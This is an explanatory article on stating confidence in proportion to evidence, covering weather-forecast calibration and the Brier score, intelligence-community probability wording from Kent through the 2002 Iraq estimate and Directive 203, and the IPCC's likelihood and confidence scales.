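# Stating confidence in proportion to evidence: how institutions and AI systems report certainty, doubt and mixed findings

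## What it means for stated confidence to match the evidence

Stated confidence is what a speaker says, in words or numbers, about how sure it is of a claim. Intelligence agencies, climate panels, health authorities and drug regulators routinely state confidence, and AI language models (programs that generate text in reply to a request) now do so too. A statement firmer than the evidence supports is false certainty, and one more doubtful than the evidence supports is false uncertainty. Either can do harm, because people act on these statements. Weather forecasting has the clearest standard for identifying such errors, because forecasters state probabilities every day and everyone can soon see what the weather was.

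A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70 of every hundred days when they give a 70% chance of rain, and on about 20 of every hundred when they give a 20% chance. A single day can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 70% chance of rain leaves a 30% chance that the day stays dry. But after a hundred 70% forecasts, anyone can count how many of those days were wet.

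Even when a forecast is well calibrated, the observed frequency can differ from the stated probability by chance. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked forecasts from the US cable network and website at 42 locations. They called a probability miscalibrated only when the observed frequency fell outside the range that chance alone would produce 99 times in 100. For a 70% forecast made on 100 days, that range is roughly 58% to 82%; for 1,000 days, it is 66% to 74%. A much larger study by Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, used almost 13 million forecasts and found that The Weather Channel's 70% forecasts for the next day were clearly miscalibrated. Rain followed them 84% of the time, more often than it followed the 80% forecasts.

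A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and tell people almost nothing. At Bickel and Kim's locations, rain fell on about 21% of days, so someone who forecast a 21% chance of rain every morning would match the observed frequency. But that forecast wouldn't help a farmer choose between today and tomorrow for cutting hay. The 21% is the base rate, the frequency of the event over all occasions. The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the days that turn out wet than to the days that turn out dry.

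Harder questions reduce discrimination but need not reduce calibration. Rain nine days off is harder to foresee than rain this afternoon, so forecasts that far ahead can't separate wet days from dry ones as well. A forecaster who knows little about a day can still be calibrated by giving a probability near the base rate. The Weather Channel's long-range forecasts of 2004–06, which its human forecasters rarely adjusted, often strayed too far from that rate. The two most common probabilities for eight days ahead were 0% and 60%. For nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever probability the channel gave.

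### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a single number that reflects both properties. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his worry was that forecasters would play the system, announcing whatever scored well instead of what they believed. The Brier score in its usual modern form takes the stated probability, subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference and averages the result over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Zero is perfection, and 1 takes complete certainty in the wrong direction every time. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double.)

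Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and considers saying something else.

| Forecaster says | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column weights the rainy score by 0.7 and the dry score by 0.3. In general, for a forecaster who believes *p* and says *q*, the expected score is

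*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.21, comes from the uncertainty of the weather itself, so the forecaster's wording can't reduce it. The other term is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster states and the one they believe. Claiming certainty adds 0.09 to the penalty. Stating 50% adds 0.04, and so does stating 90%, because the penalty depends on the size of the error and not its direction. The forecaster avoids any added penalty only by stating the 70% they believe.

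Statisticians call a score with this property proper. This score is proper because it squares the distance between forecast and outcome. If it used the plain distance, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do best by overstating their confidence. Brier wrote that, with squaring, a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

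A forecaster who always gives the same probability also does badly. Brier listed ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On the modern scale, where lower is better, the forecasts scored 0.095, while saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.21. Ten forecasts are too few to say much about whoever made them, but the example shows how much a score can improve when a forecaster gives higher probabilities on the occasions when it rains.

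A raw score also depends on the difficulty of the task. For example, it is easy to score well when forecasting rain in a desert. Forecasters therefore compare it with the score they would have earned by using only the local base rate. In Bickel and Kim's data, The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts had 36% less error than the base rate, but its eight-day forecasts had 12% more, so the local average was the better guide that far ahead. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same score to the probabilities that language models attach to their own answers.

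### Likelihood, confidence in the evidence, and the decision

A rain forecast states a likelihood, the probability that a claim is true or that an event will happen. Institutions tend to mix up likelihood with confidence in the evidence and with the decision about what to do. Confidence in the evidence is a judgement of how much evidence supports the likelihood and how good and consistent that evidence is. Readers will differ on whether "We have low confidence that the river will flood" means that a flood is improbable, that the gauges are poor, or that nobody needs to fill sandbags.

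van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, separate likelihood from confidence in the evidence with a coin. (Their terms are direct and indirect uncertainty.) Someone flips a coin and covers it, and the probability of heads is one half. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, and how far to trust the one half depends on what is known about the trickster.

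Suppose there is a 5% chance that the trickster's coin has two heads and a 5% chance that it has two tails. The probability of heads on the first flip is still one half, the same as for a coin from the bank. If both coins then land heads five times in a row, the probability of another head stays at 50% for the bank's coin but rises to 82% for the trickster's. Low confidence in the evidence means that a little new information could change the likelihood a lot.

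For somebody who has to bet on the next coin flip, a probability of 50% already contains all the relevant doubt, and a second statement about how much more evidence could change it would only confuse them. That statement is useful to somebody who can wait or gather more evidence, because they need to know whether five more flips would change the estimate.

The decision also depends on what is at stake. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out the standard rule for users of weather forecasts. Protection costs *C*, and without it the bad event, which has likelihood *p*, brings a loss *L*. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, so protection is worth buying when *p* is above the decision threshold, *C*/*L*. If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 10%. At a likelihood of 15%, doing nothing costs 15 on average and protecting costs 10.

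An institution in that position should protect against the event even though it rightly expects the event not to happen. It can say both that the event is unlikely and that it is acting because protection costs little compared with the loss. It doesn't need to exaggerate the 15% to 60% to justify the spending. The rule does require someone to put a number on the loss, which will often be the hardest part. Palmer and Richardson, who count human suffering among the losses, simply assume that this can be done.

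A flood in North Dakota shows what can happen when forecasters leave out the likelihood. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces the statistician Nate Silver's account of it. In April 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, where the levees could hold 52 feet. The record of its earlier flood forecasts implied about a 35% chance that the river would overflow the levees. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes.

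The evidence suggested that overtopping was unlikely, but a 35% chance was still far above any sensible threshold for sandbagging. The Service gave the public only the 49-foot figure. Its forecasters later told researchers they feared people would lose confidence in a forecast that included uncertainty. Curry comments that local managers should have worried about any forecast so close to the limit. That seems fair, though without the margin of error they would have had to guess how much to worry.

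The main practical argument for publishing a probability instead of a yes or no is that people who face different stakes have different thresholds for acting. Palmer and Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast for rainfall above 5 millimetres a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. The yes-or-no forecast came from a single high-resolution computer run, and the probabilities came from an ensemble of many runs. For users with very low or very high thresholds, the single run was no better than the base rate. The probabilities were more useful than the single run at every threshold.

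The same article gives a result from the meteorologist Allan Murphy showing that the value of a set of forecasts, averaged evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1, equals its proportional improvement on the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate. Real thresholds are not spread evenly. When the possible loss is the flooding of a city, they are mostly low, and a good average score may give little assurance that the forecasts are useful at those thresholds.

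### Mixed evidence and one-off judgements

Two forecasters can give a 50% chance of rain for different reasons. One has no instruments and works in a town where it rains on half of all days. The other has two computer models with long, good records. One model gives a 90% chance and the other 10%, and she has no reason to prefer either, so she averages them.

The forecaster without instruments has scarce evidence and should collect more. The forecaster with two models has mixed evidence, meaning good evidence that points in different directions. She needs to find out why the models disagree, and running them again will not help much. If she reports "limited evidence", she misdescribes her situation, and if she quotes only the model that gives 90%, she hides the disagreement and overstates her certainty. A single scale from low to high has no obvious way to show that evidence is good but divided.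 Van der Bles and colleagues mention a scale by Kandlikar and colleagues that rates confidence on both the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement among experts.

Forecasters can predict rain many times, but the question of whether a particular government has a particular weapon arises only once, and neither answer would refute an analyst who said 70%. We can still test an institution's confidence by collecting every claim to which it gave 70%, on any subject, and counting how many proved true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did something like this in a long-term study of political experts. According to Silver's article, events that the experts described as absolutely certain failed to happen 25% of the time. Daily feedback evidently doesn't make people calibrated either, unless someone keeps track of the results. In another study that Silver cites, when television meteorologists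 in Kansas City gave a 100% chance of rain, a third of the days stayed dry.

Bulk checking requires enough claims, recorded in a form that events can settle, with either a number or a phrase of fixed meaning, such as those in the verbal scales that US intelligence and the UN's climate panel use. The claims must also be reasonably independent, because twenty judgements that rest on one dishonest informant will fail together and count for little more than one. Even rain forecasts don't fully meet this condition. Bickel and colleagues treat theirs as independent, but say that this is certainly untrue and that the true margin of error is wider. A bulk check evaluates the forecaster, and cannot show that a particular 70% forecast was careful.

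### The incentive to shade a forecast

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they care about the score, and audiences judge them differently. Silver wrote that people forgive a forecaster when predicted rain doesn't come, but curse the forecaster when unpredicted rain ruins a picnic. A commercial forecaster therefore has a reason to say 20% when the real chance is 5%. This is usually called wet bias, and The Weather Channel's forecasts of 2004–06 had it. Bickel and Kim found 4,930 occasions on which the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, and it rained on 5.5% of them. In extracts that Curry reproduces, Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, says that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble".

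The incentive may not be the whole explanation. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, point to the software. The channel's forecasters changed a verbal description, such as from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest change to the underlying probabilities that would fit the new words. The program appears to have treated all probabilities below 30% as much the same "dry" forecast. Both explanations could be true, and the rainfall data cannot distinguish between them. Rose's remark does suggest that the company had little reason to fix the problem quickly.

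Shading of this kind makes no difference to people who would carry an umbrella at 2%, but it can harm people with higher thresholds. A user with the 10% threshold from before hears "20%" and pays 10 for protection. The real chance is 5.5%, so doing nothing would have lost 5.5 on average, and the user is on average 4.5 worse off each time. By building caution into the stated likelihood, the forecaster has made a decision for the user that the user can't see or undo.

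By 2008–10 the bias had mostly gone, at least on average. Across all forecast lead times, The Weather Channel's mean forecast was within about one percentage point of the actual frequency of rain. The National Weather Service now understated the chance of rain by 3 to 4.5 points. Part of that gap may be because the Service's website usually left out figures of 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero.

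The channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, because it believed users would take the figure to mean that the forecaster did not know. Where it rains about one day in five, 50% is more than double the base rate and a strong claim about that day. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the policy made the forecasts worse.

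## US intelligence: the 2002 Iraq estimate and the standards that followed

Weather forecasters routinely publish probabilities, but intelligence analysts have mostly used words. The US intelligence agencies give senior officials their joint view of a question in a National Intelligence Estimate. In a March 1951 estimate, they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility".

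Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked over the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled that a few days after it appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed on the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

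No attack came in 1951, but nobody could use the judgement to assess the board's calibration because it was unclear which probability to score.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that these distinctions were too fine for the evidence or for readers. They started again with five ranges of odds and then chose words for each.

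| Likelihood | Kent's phrase |
|---|---|
| 93%, give or take about 6 | Almost certain |
| 75%, give or take about 12 | Probable |
| 50%, give or take about 10 | Chances about even |
| 30%, give or take about 10 | Probably not |
| 7%, give or take about 5 | Almost certainly not |

Kent reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds analysts could not estimate. He banned adjectives in front of it, because "serious possibility" suggests odds without stating any. He also saw that his own table could mislead readers about dangers. A 30% chance of something dangerous matters a great deal, but a reader who sees "improbable" will probably take it less seriously than the writer intended.

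Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them the "poets", and one replied that he was trying to give language "a bogus precision". Others used the same words for different odds. Analysts of aerial photographs, for example, said "possible" roughly where Kent would have said "probable". Wark surveyed usage at about the same time in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms. The CIA later republished Kent's essay with a note that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail". When the agencies wrote about Iraq in 2002, they had no common rule for which percentages their words stood for.

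### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, with the US government considering war, a senator asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes within three weeks, though estimates usually take several months. The CIA published *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), which gave the view of all the agencies involved, not only the CIA's. Its key judgements included the flat statement that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Other key judgements were that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it and that, in the view of most agencies, it was already rebuilding its nuclear programme.

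A list at the end of the estimate gave the agencies' confidence levels. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, and about whether in desperation he would share them with al-Qaeda.

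The United States invaded in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country afterwards, found almost none of this. Iraq had not tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The team found no biological weapons and no substantial chemical stockpile. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, compared each judgement with the evidence analysts had at the time. Its *Case Study* considered it reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors. It mainly criticised analysts for letting that suspicion become a presumption and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

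The biological judgement is the clearest case. In the late 1990s the agencies wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. They later changed "could have" to "has", largely because of one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service did not let Americans question him directly until the spring of 2004, and that May the CIA withdrew his reports as fabricated.

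Three other informants had seemed to back up Curveball, with one report each. One later took back his story, and officials had identified another as a fabricator before the estimate came out. Curveball's hundred reports all came from one person, so they were worth little more than a single report, and nobody in the US had been able to test his account properly. Analysts in 2002 could have known that "high confidence" was the wrong description of this kind of evidence, even though they could not have known that the weapons did not exist.

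The chemical judgement had even less direct support. The agencies estimated a stockpile of between 100 and 500 tonnes, "much of it added in the last year", while conceding that they had little specific information. They based the total mostly on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons and on its capacity to make new ones. They inferred the recent addition largely from satellite pictures of activity at ammunition depots. The United States had more than doubled its imagery of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. They may have seen more activity partly because they had more pictures.

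A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. After Curveball's reports arrived, they reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. The Commission called this "layering", which meant building one judgement on another without accounting for the uncertainty in the first.

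Kent had shown in a footnote how quickly such doubt accumulates. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" literally means 56%. A third layer of 75% lowers the figure to 42%, so a conclusion that needs three steps, each with a 75% chance given the one before, is more likely false than true.

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes, and the CIA concluded that they were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. They had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's rocket specialists reassured the CIA by calling the tubes' specifications excessive for a rocket. The specialists later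 told the Commission that they had not known the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or the Italian one it was based on.

Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets. CIA analysts called this a cover story and counted it as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. But Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement should hardly have changed the likelihood that they were for centrifuges. Analysts also treated missing evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. The Commission wrote that they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

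### The dissent, and what "most agencies" concealed

The estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, known as INR, which wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear effort. INR said that Iraq might be making such an effort but that the evidence was inadequate to say so, and it declined to predict when Iraq could have a bomb. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because of the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes and the lack of secrecy around the purchases. In an annex, it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

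INR was also partly wrong. Its dissent said that Iraq was pursuing "at least a limited effort" to maintain and acquire nuclear capabilities, but the postwar search found no such effort. The president's summary gave the phrase as "at most, a limited" effort, which is a different claim. INR still came closer than the majority by declining to estimate a date that the evidence could not support.

INR was the only agency to dissent from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This made the majority look stronger than it was, because the agencies in it disagreed about the main reason for their conclusion. The CIA and the DIA said they would not have reached it without the tubes. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other purchases and from reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The other agencies gave the uranium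 reports little weight, and the main ones turned out to be based on forged documents. The phrase "most agencies believe" hid this disagreement and gave the view of the Department of Energy's centrifuge experts no more weight than any other agency's.

An Energy Department analyst later told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". The analyst denied any political pressure, and the Commission found no evidence of it. Still, the remark suggests that the department knew which answer would be unwelcome.

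The estimate contained many caveats, but in places where they did little good. The agencies twice told the reader that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts said afterwards that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. Such caution can be sensible when deciding whether to issue protective suits, but the analysts built it into the estimate without saying so, much as The Weather Channel did when it reported a 5% chance of rain as 20%.

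### What the public read

Days later the government released an unclassified version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The White House released part of the classified text in July 2003. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces that text, so readers can compare it with the unclassified version.

In the classified version, the agencies wrote "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version omitted "We judge that". The public key judgements also left out INR's dissent, the confidence levels and the admission that the agencies had little specific information on the chemical stockpile. They omitted the low-confidence judgements about when Saddam would use his weapons, which were relevant to a decision about going to war. Later, the public paper mentioned that some specialists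 thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own nuclear experts.

In the classified text the agencies wrote, "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. The nearest equivalent in the public paper was that Baghdad's concealment meant such information was "yet to be uncovered", which treated the lack of evidence as a sign of guilt. The public version was more cautious about mustard gas and sarin, adding "probably" to the classified claim that Iraq was making them. But overall, the editing made the claims firmer. Congress voted to authorise war the following week.

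Kent's office had once guarded against this kind of loss. It had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office printed across the tables in red that nobody should use them without the full cautionary text, in case the two became separated.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed both documents in 2004. The PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes the committee's finding that the conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting". *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) says the committee found that the public paper exaggerated and distorted evidence the CIA had given Congress only days before.

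The reviewers also looked at how doubt disappears between the analyst and the decision-maker. The Commission criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning. The articles left little room for doubt and the headlines left none, and a run of reports from one source could look like a series of confirmations. Rules about written wording can't do much about doubt that is lost in conversation. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) presents the third review by a group of former intelligence officers under contract to the director of central intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Kerr Report* (Lewis, 2005), the group says that close personal contact between analysts and officials, without the usual written caveats, probably made the conclusions sound more certain than the facts allowed.

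### Directive 203

In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring the agencies to check, among other things, whether their analysts properly expressed uncertainty. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, put this requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203. The revised version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gave all the agencies something like Kent's table.

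| Likelihood | Words | Alternative words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts must use one of the two sets of words, and if they mix the sets, they must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. The bands differ from Kent's, so for a probability of 85% he would have written "probable", while an analyst today should write "very likely". Any fixed scale like this depends on readers seeing or remembering the same table.

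Analysts then state their confidence in the evidence separately from likelihood, based on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and their own understanding of the subject. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. They should also explain the source of the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new information would change it.

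Three further rules deal with evidence. First, analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including the sources' access, motives and any chance of deception, and should identify which sources matter most to the conclusion. Second, they should separate what they have learned from what they assume. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Third, they must assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious effects.

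Applied to Iraq's biological weapons in 2002, these rules might have produced something like this:

> Iraq probably has biological weapons. We have low confidence in this judgement. The reports of mobile plants come almost entirely from one informant, whom we have not been able to question. We assume that Iraq kept the old stocks it has not accounted for. It may instead have destroyed them but kept poor records, or wanted its neighbours to think it still had them. Direct access to the informant would do most to change our view.

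That would still have been wrong in saying that the weapons probably existed. But a reader would have known that the judgement might not hold up if one man was lying, and what to ask for next.

The Directive also has a rule against excessive doubt. Analysts should make the difficult judgements their readers need, even at the risk of being wrong. They must explain when a judgement has changed and point out significant differences between agencies. ODNI's reviewers and the agencies themselves grade samples of finished work against the standards.

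A remaining weakness is that the Directive never defined its confidence levels. The likelihood table defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, but there is no equivalent for "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence, so agencies have applied those words inconsistently. The National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence officers, described the agencies' implementation of the levels as "a struggle" because they were undefined. Two technical amendments since 2015 strengthened the position of the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, and required annual training in the standards, but neither changed the likelihood table or defined the confidence levels.

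### A published split: the origin of COVID-19

The agencies' judgements on COVID-19 show how much reporting practice has changed since 2002. The agencies disagree about whether the first human infection came from an animal or from a research-related incident, most likely at a laboratory in Wuhan. ODNI published summaries of their positions in August 2021 and June 2023 without merging them into a single answer. After the CIA changed its view in January 2025, the positions were as follows.

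| Agency | Origin judged more likely | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| FBI | Laboratory-associated incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory-associated incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related (previously undecided) | Low |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | None given |

This is more useful than "most agencies believe the virus had a natural origin", though that would have been a fair summary of the count in 2021. The agencies work from much of the same material, so their votes are not independent, and a five-to-three split does not imply a 63% probability. ODNI explained in 2021 that the disagreement came largely from how agencies weighed intelligence reports against scientific papers, and from gaps in both. It also listed evidence that would help, such as clinical samples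 and fuller data on the earliest cases. In 2023 it added that the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident for different reasons, the kind of detail that readers did not get about the aluminium tubes.

A single rating of "low" confidence covers evidence that is both mixed and scarce. Some findings point towards the market where many early cases clustered, and some circumstances point towards the city's coronavirus research. The records that might settle the question are missing or out of reach in China.

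Even with this format, the CIA's change left unclear how far its view had moved. The agency said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and that both remained plausible. Officials told reporters that the change came from a new look at existing evidence, not from new intelligence. "More likely" is not one of the Directive's terms. It could mean 51% or 75%, and a move from 50% to 51% would be a very small change. The CIA also combined the confidence level and the likelihood in one sentence, which the Directive forbids in finished analysis. Many headlines reported simply that the CIA now favoured a lab leak. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 website with a page headed "Lab Leak", which presented a lab leak as the true origin.

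### "Low confidence" after the strikes on Iran

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced that they had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later, news organisations reported a leaked early DIA assessment that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. Administration officials, including the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the assessment was preliminary and low-confidence, and repeatedly cited this as a reason to dismiss it.

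Low confidence meant that the estimated delay of "a few months" could easily be revised up or down, because analysts had been working for only a day or two on damage that was mostly underground. That was a good reason not to treat the estimate as settled, but it did not support "obliterated", a much stronger claim made within hours of the attack on less evidence.

Later estimates were higher. The CIA's director said on 25 June that new intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair, and in early July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. If those later figures are right, the DIA's first estimate was too low, and the agency was right to warn about its evidence.

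The public argument was mostly about the label and hardly touched on the reasons behind it. People can easily take "low confidence" to mean "probably wrong". A sentence such as "we have not yet seen inside the tunnels, and expect better information within weeks" is harder to misread or use as a rebuttal. The Directive already calls for analysts to give such reasons, but leakers and press secretaries don't have to repeat them. Experiments have also found that lay readers often misunderstand the probability words themselves.

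### How accurate are the analysts, and do numbers help?

None of these cases shows whether intelligence analysts are generally overconfident. That requires a bulk check of many forecasts.

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, each with a numerical probability, with what happened. Both calibration and discrimination were very good. The main error was underconfidence, which is a form of false uncertainty in this report's terms. Events that analysts called probable happened more often than the stated figures implied, and events that they called improbable happened less often. The underconfidence was greater for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policy. Moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 after the fact removed much of the error.

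One explanation is that analysts become cautious where a mistake would harm them most, though the data can't separate this from other causes. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply choosing probabilities near the middle. The study covers one country's analysts, and many of the questions were fairly easy. It scored only forecasts whose outcomes later became known, so it didn't test judgements on hidden facts, such as whether Iraq had weapons. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence analysts cannot use numbers sensibly.

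The usual objection to numerical probabilities, which Kent heard from the poets, is that an analyst who writes "63%" seems to claim more precision than the evidence can support, whereas "likely" is honestly vague. If the objection is right, rounding such numbers to the nearest verbal category should not make estimates less accurate, because the extra detail was only noise.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested how rounding probabilities to categories affects the accuracy of forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts from a US government-sponsored tournament in which volunteers gave numerical probabilities for political and economic events around the world. They rounded the forecasts to several sets of categories, including the seven in Directive 203, and scored both versions against the outcomes. Rounding consistently made the forecasts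 less accurate. The loss of accuracy was larger for the best forecasters, and it was not limited to extreme probabilities or questions about the near future.

The Brier score gives a rough measure of the loss. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster thinks an event has a 57% chance and calls it "likely", which the reader takes to mean 67.5%, the middle of the term's band. That 10.5-point error adds about 0.011 to the expected score. If beliefs are spread evenly across the band, the average addition is about 0.005. That is small compared with an ordinary forecaster's errors, but it is about 5% of the score of 0.095 for Brier's ten rain forecasts.

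For some decisions the loss is much greater than the average suggests. "Almost no chance" covers probabilities from 1% to 5%. If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 500, it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 2%, and the reader can't tell from the phrase whether it is.

These results contradict the claim that the extra detail is meaningless, at least for questions of this kind. They do not show that readers will understand a number correctly. Some readers may well take "63%" as a measurement, and some critics argue that much uncertainty can't be quantified at all. But an analyst can address part of the objection by giving the number and then saying, in a separate sentence, how weak the evidence is. For example, a probability of 50% for the trickster's coin is not falsely precise if the reader knows about the trickster.

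The tournament also differed from intelligence work. Its forecasters answered clearly worded questions, mostly from public information, and regularly learned their scores. Intelligence analysts often face a government that is trying to deceive them, and they may never learn whether they were right. It remains uncertain how much accuracy they would gain from using more precise probabilities under those conditions.

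## Climate assessment: the IPCC's scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its members are 195 governments, but scientists write its reports, and they review published studies instead of doing new ones. Many of their findings include an italicized phrase, such as *very likely* or *medium confidence*. Unlike intelligence analysts, these scientists can show readers nearly all of their evidence, but few readers will go through it, so most depend on the phrases.

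*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines these phrases, using one scale for likelihood and another for confidence in the evidence. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021–23) also follows this guidance.

### The likelihood scale

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
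| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also write "extremely likely" for 95–100% and "more likely than not" for anything above 50%. The bands overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. Authors should choose the most informative wording, so "likely" on its own usually suggests a probability between 66% and 90%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, to any of these terms when the evidence allows it.

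The IPCC's guidance tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase means a probability of between 33% and 66%, so an author who has no idea whether rainfall in a region will increase or decrease can't use it.

In US intelligence reports, "likely" means 55–80%, which overlaps with the climate definition only between 66% and 80%. An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". At 85%, the analyst would say "very likely" and the scientist only "likely". An official used to intelligence reports might therefore read "likely" in a climate report as 67.5%, the middle of the intelligence range, when the middle of the climate range (66% to 90%) is 78%. If protection is worth buying when the probability is above 70%, the official would wrongly decide against it. The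 official would also overestimate the probability of "unlikely" climate events, so both errors shift the estimates towards 50%.

### The confidence scale

Authors make two separate judgements before assigning a confidence level. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and increases with stronger evidence and greater agreement. No formula converts the nine possible combinations into confidence levels, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination.

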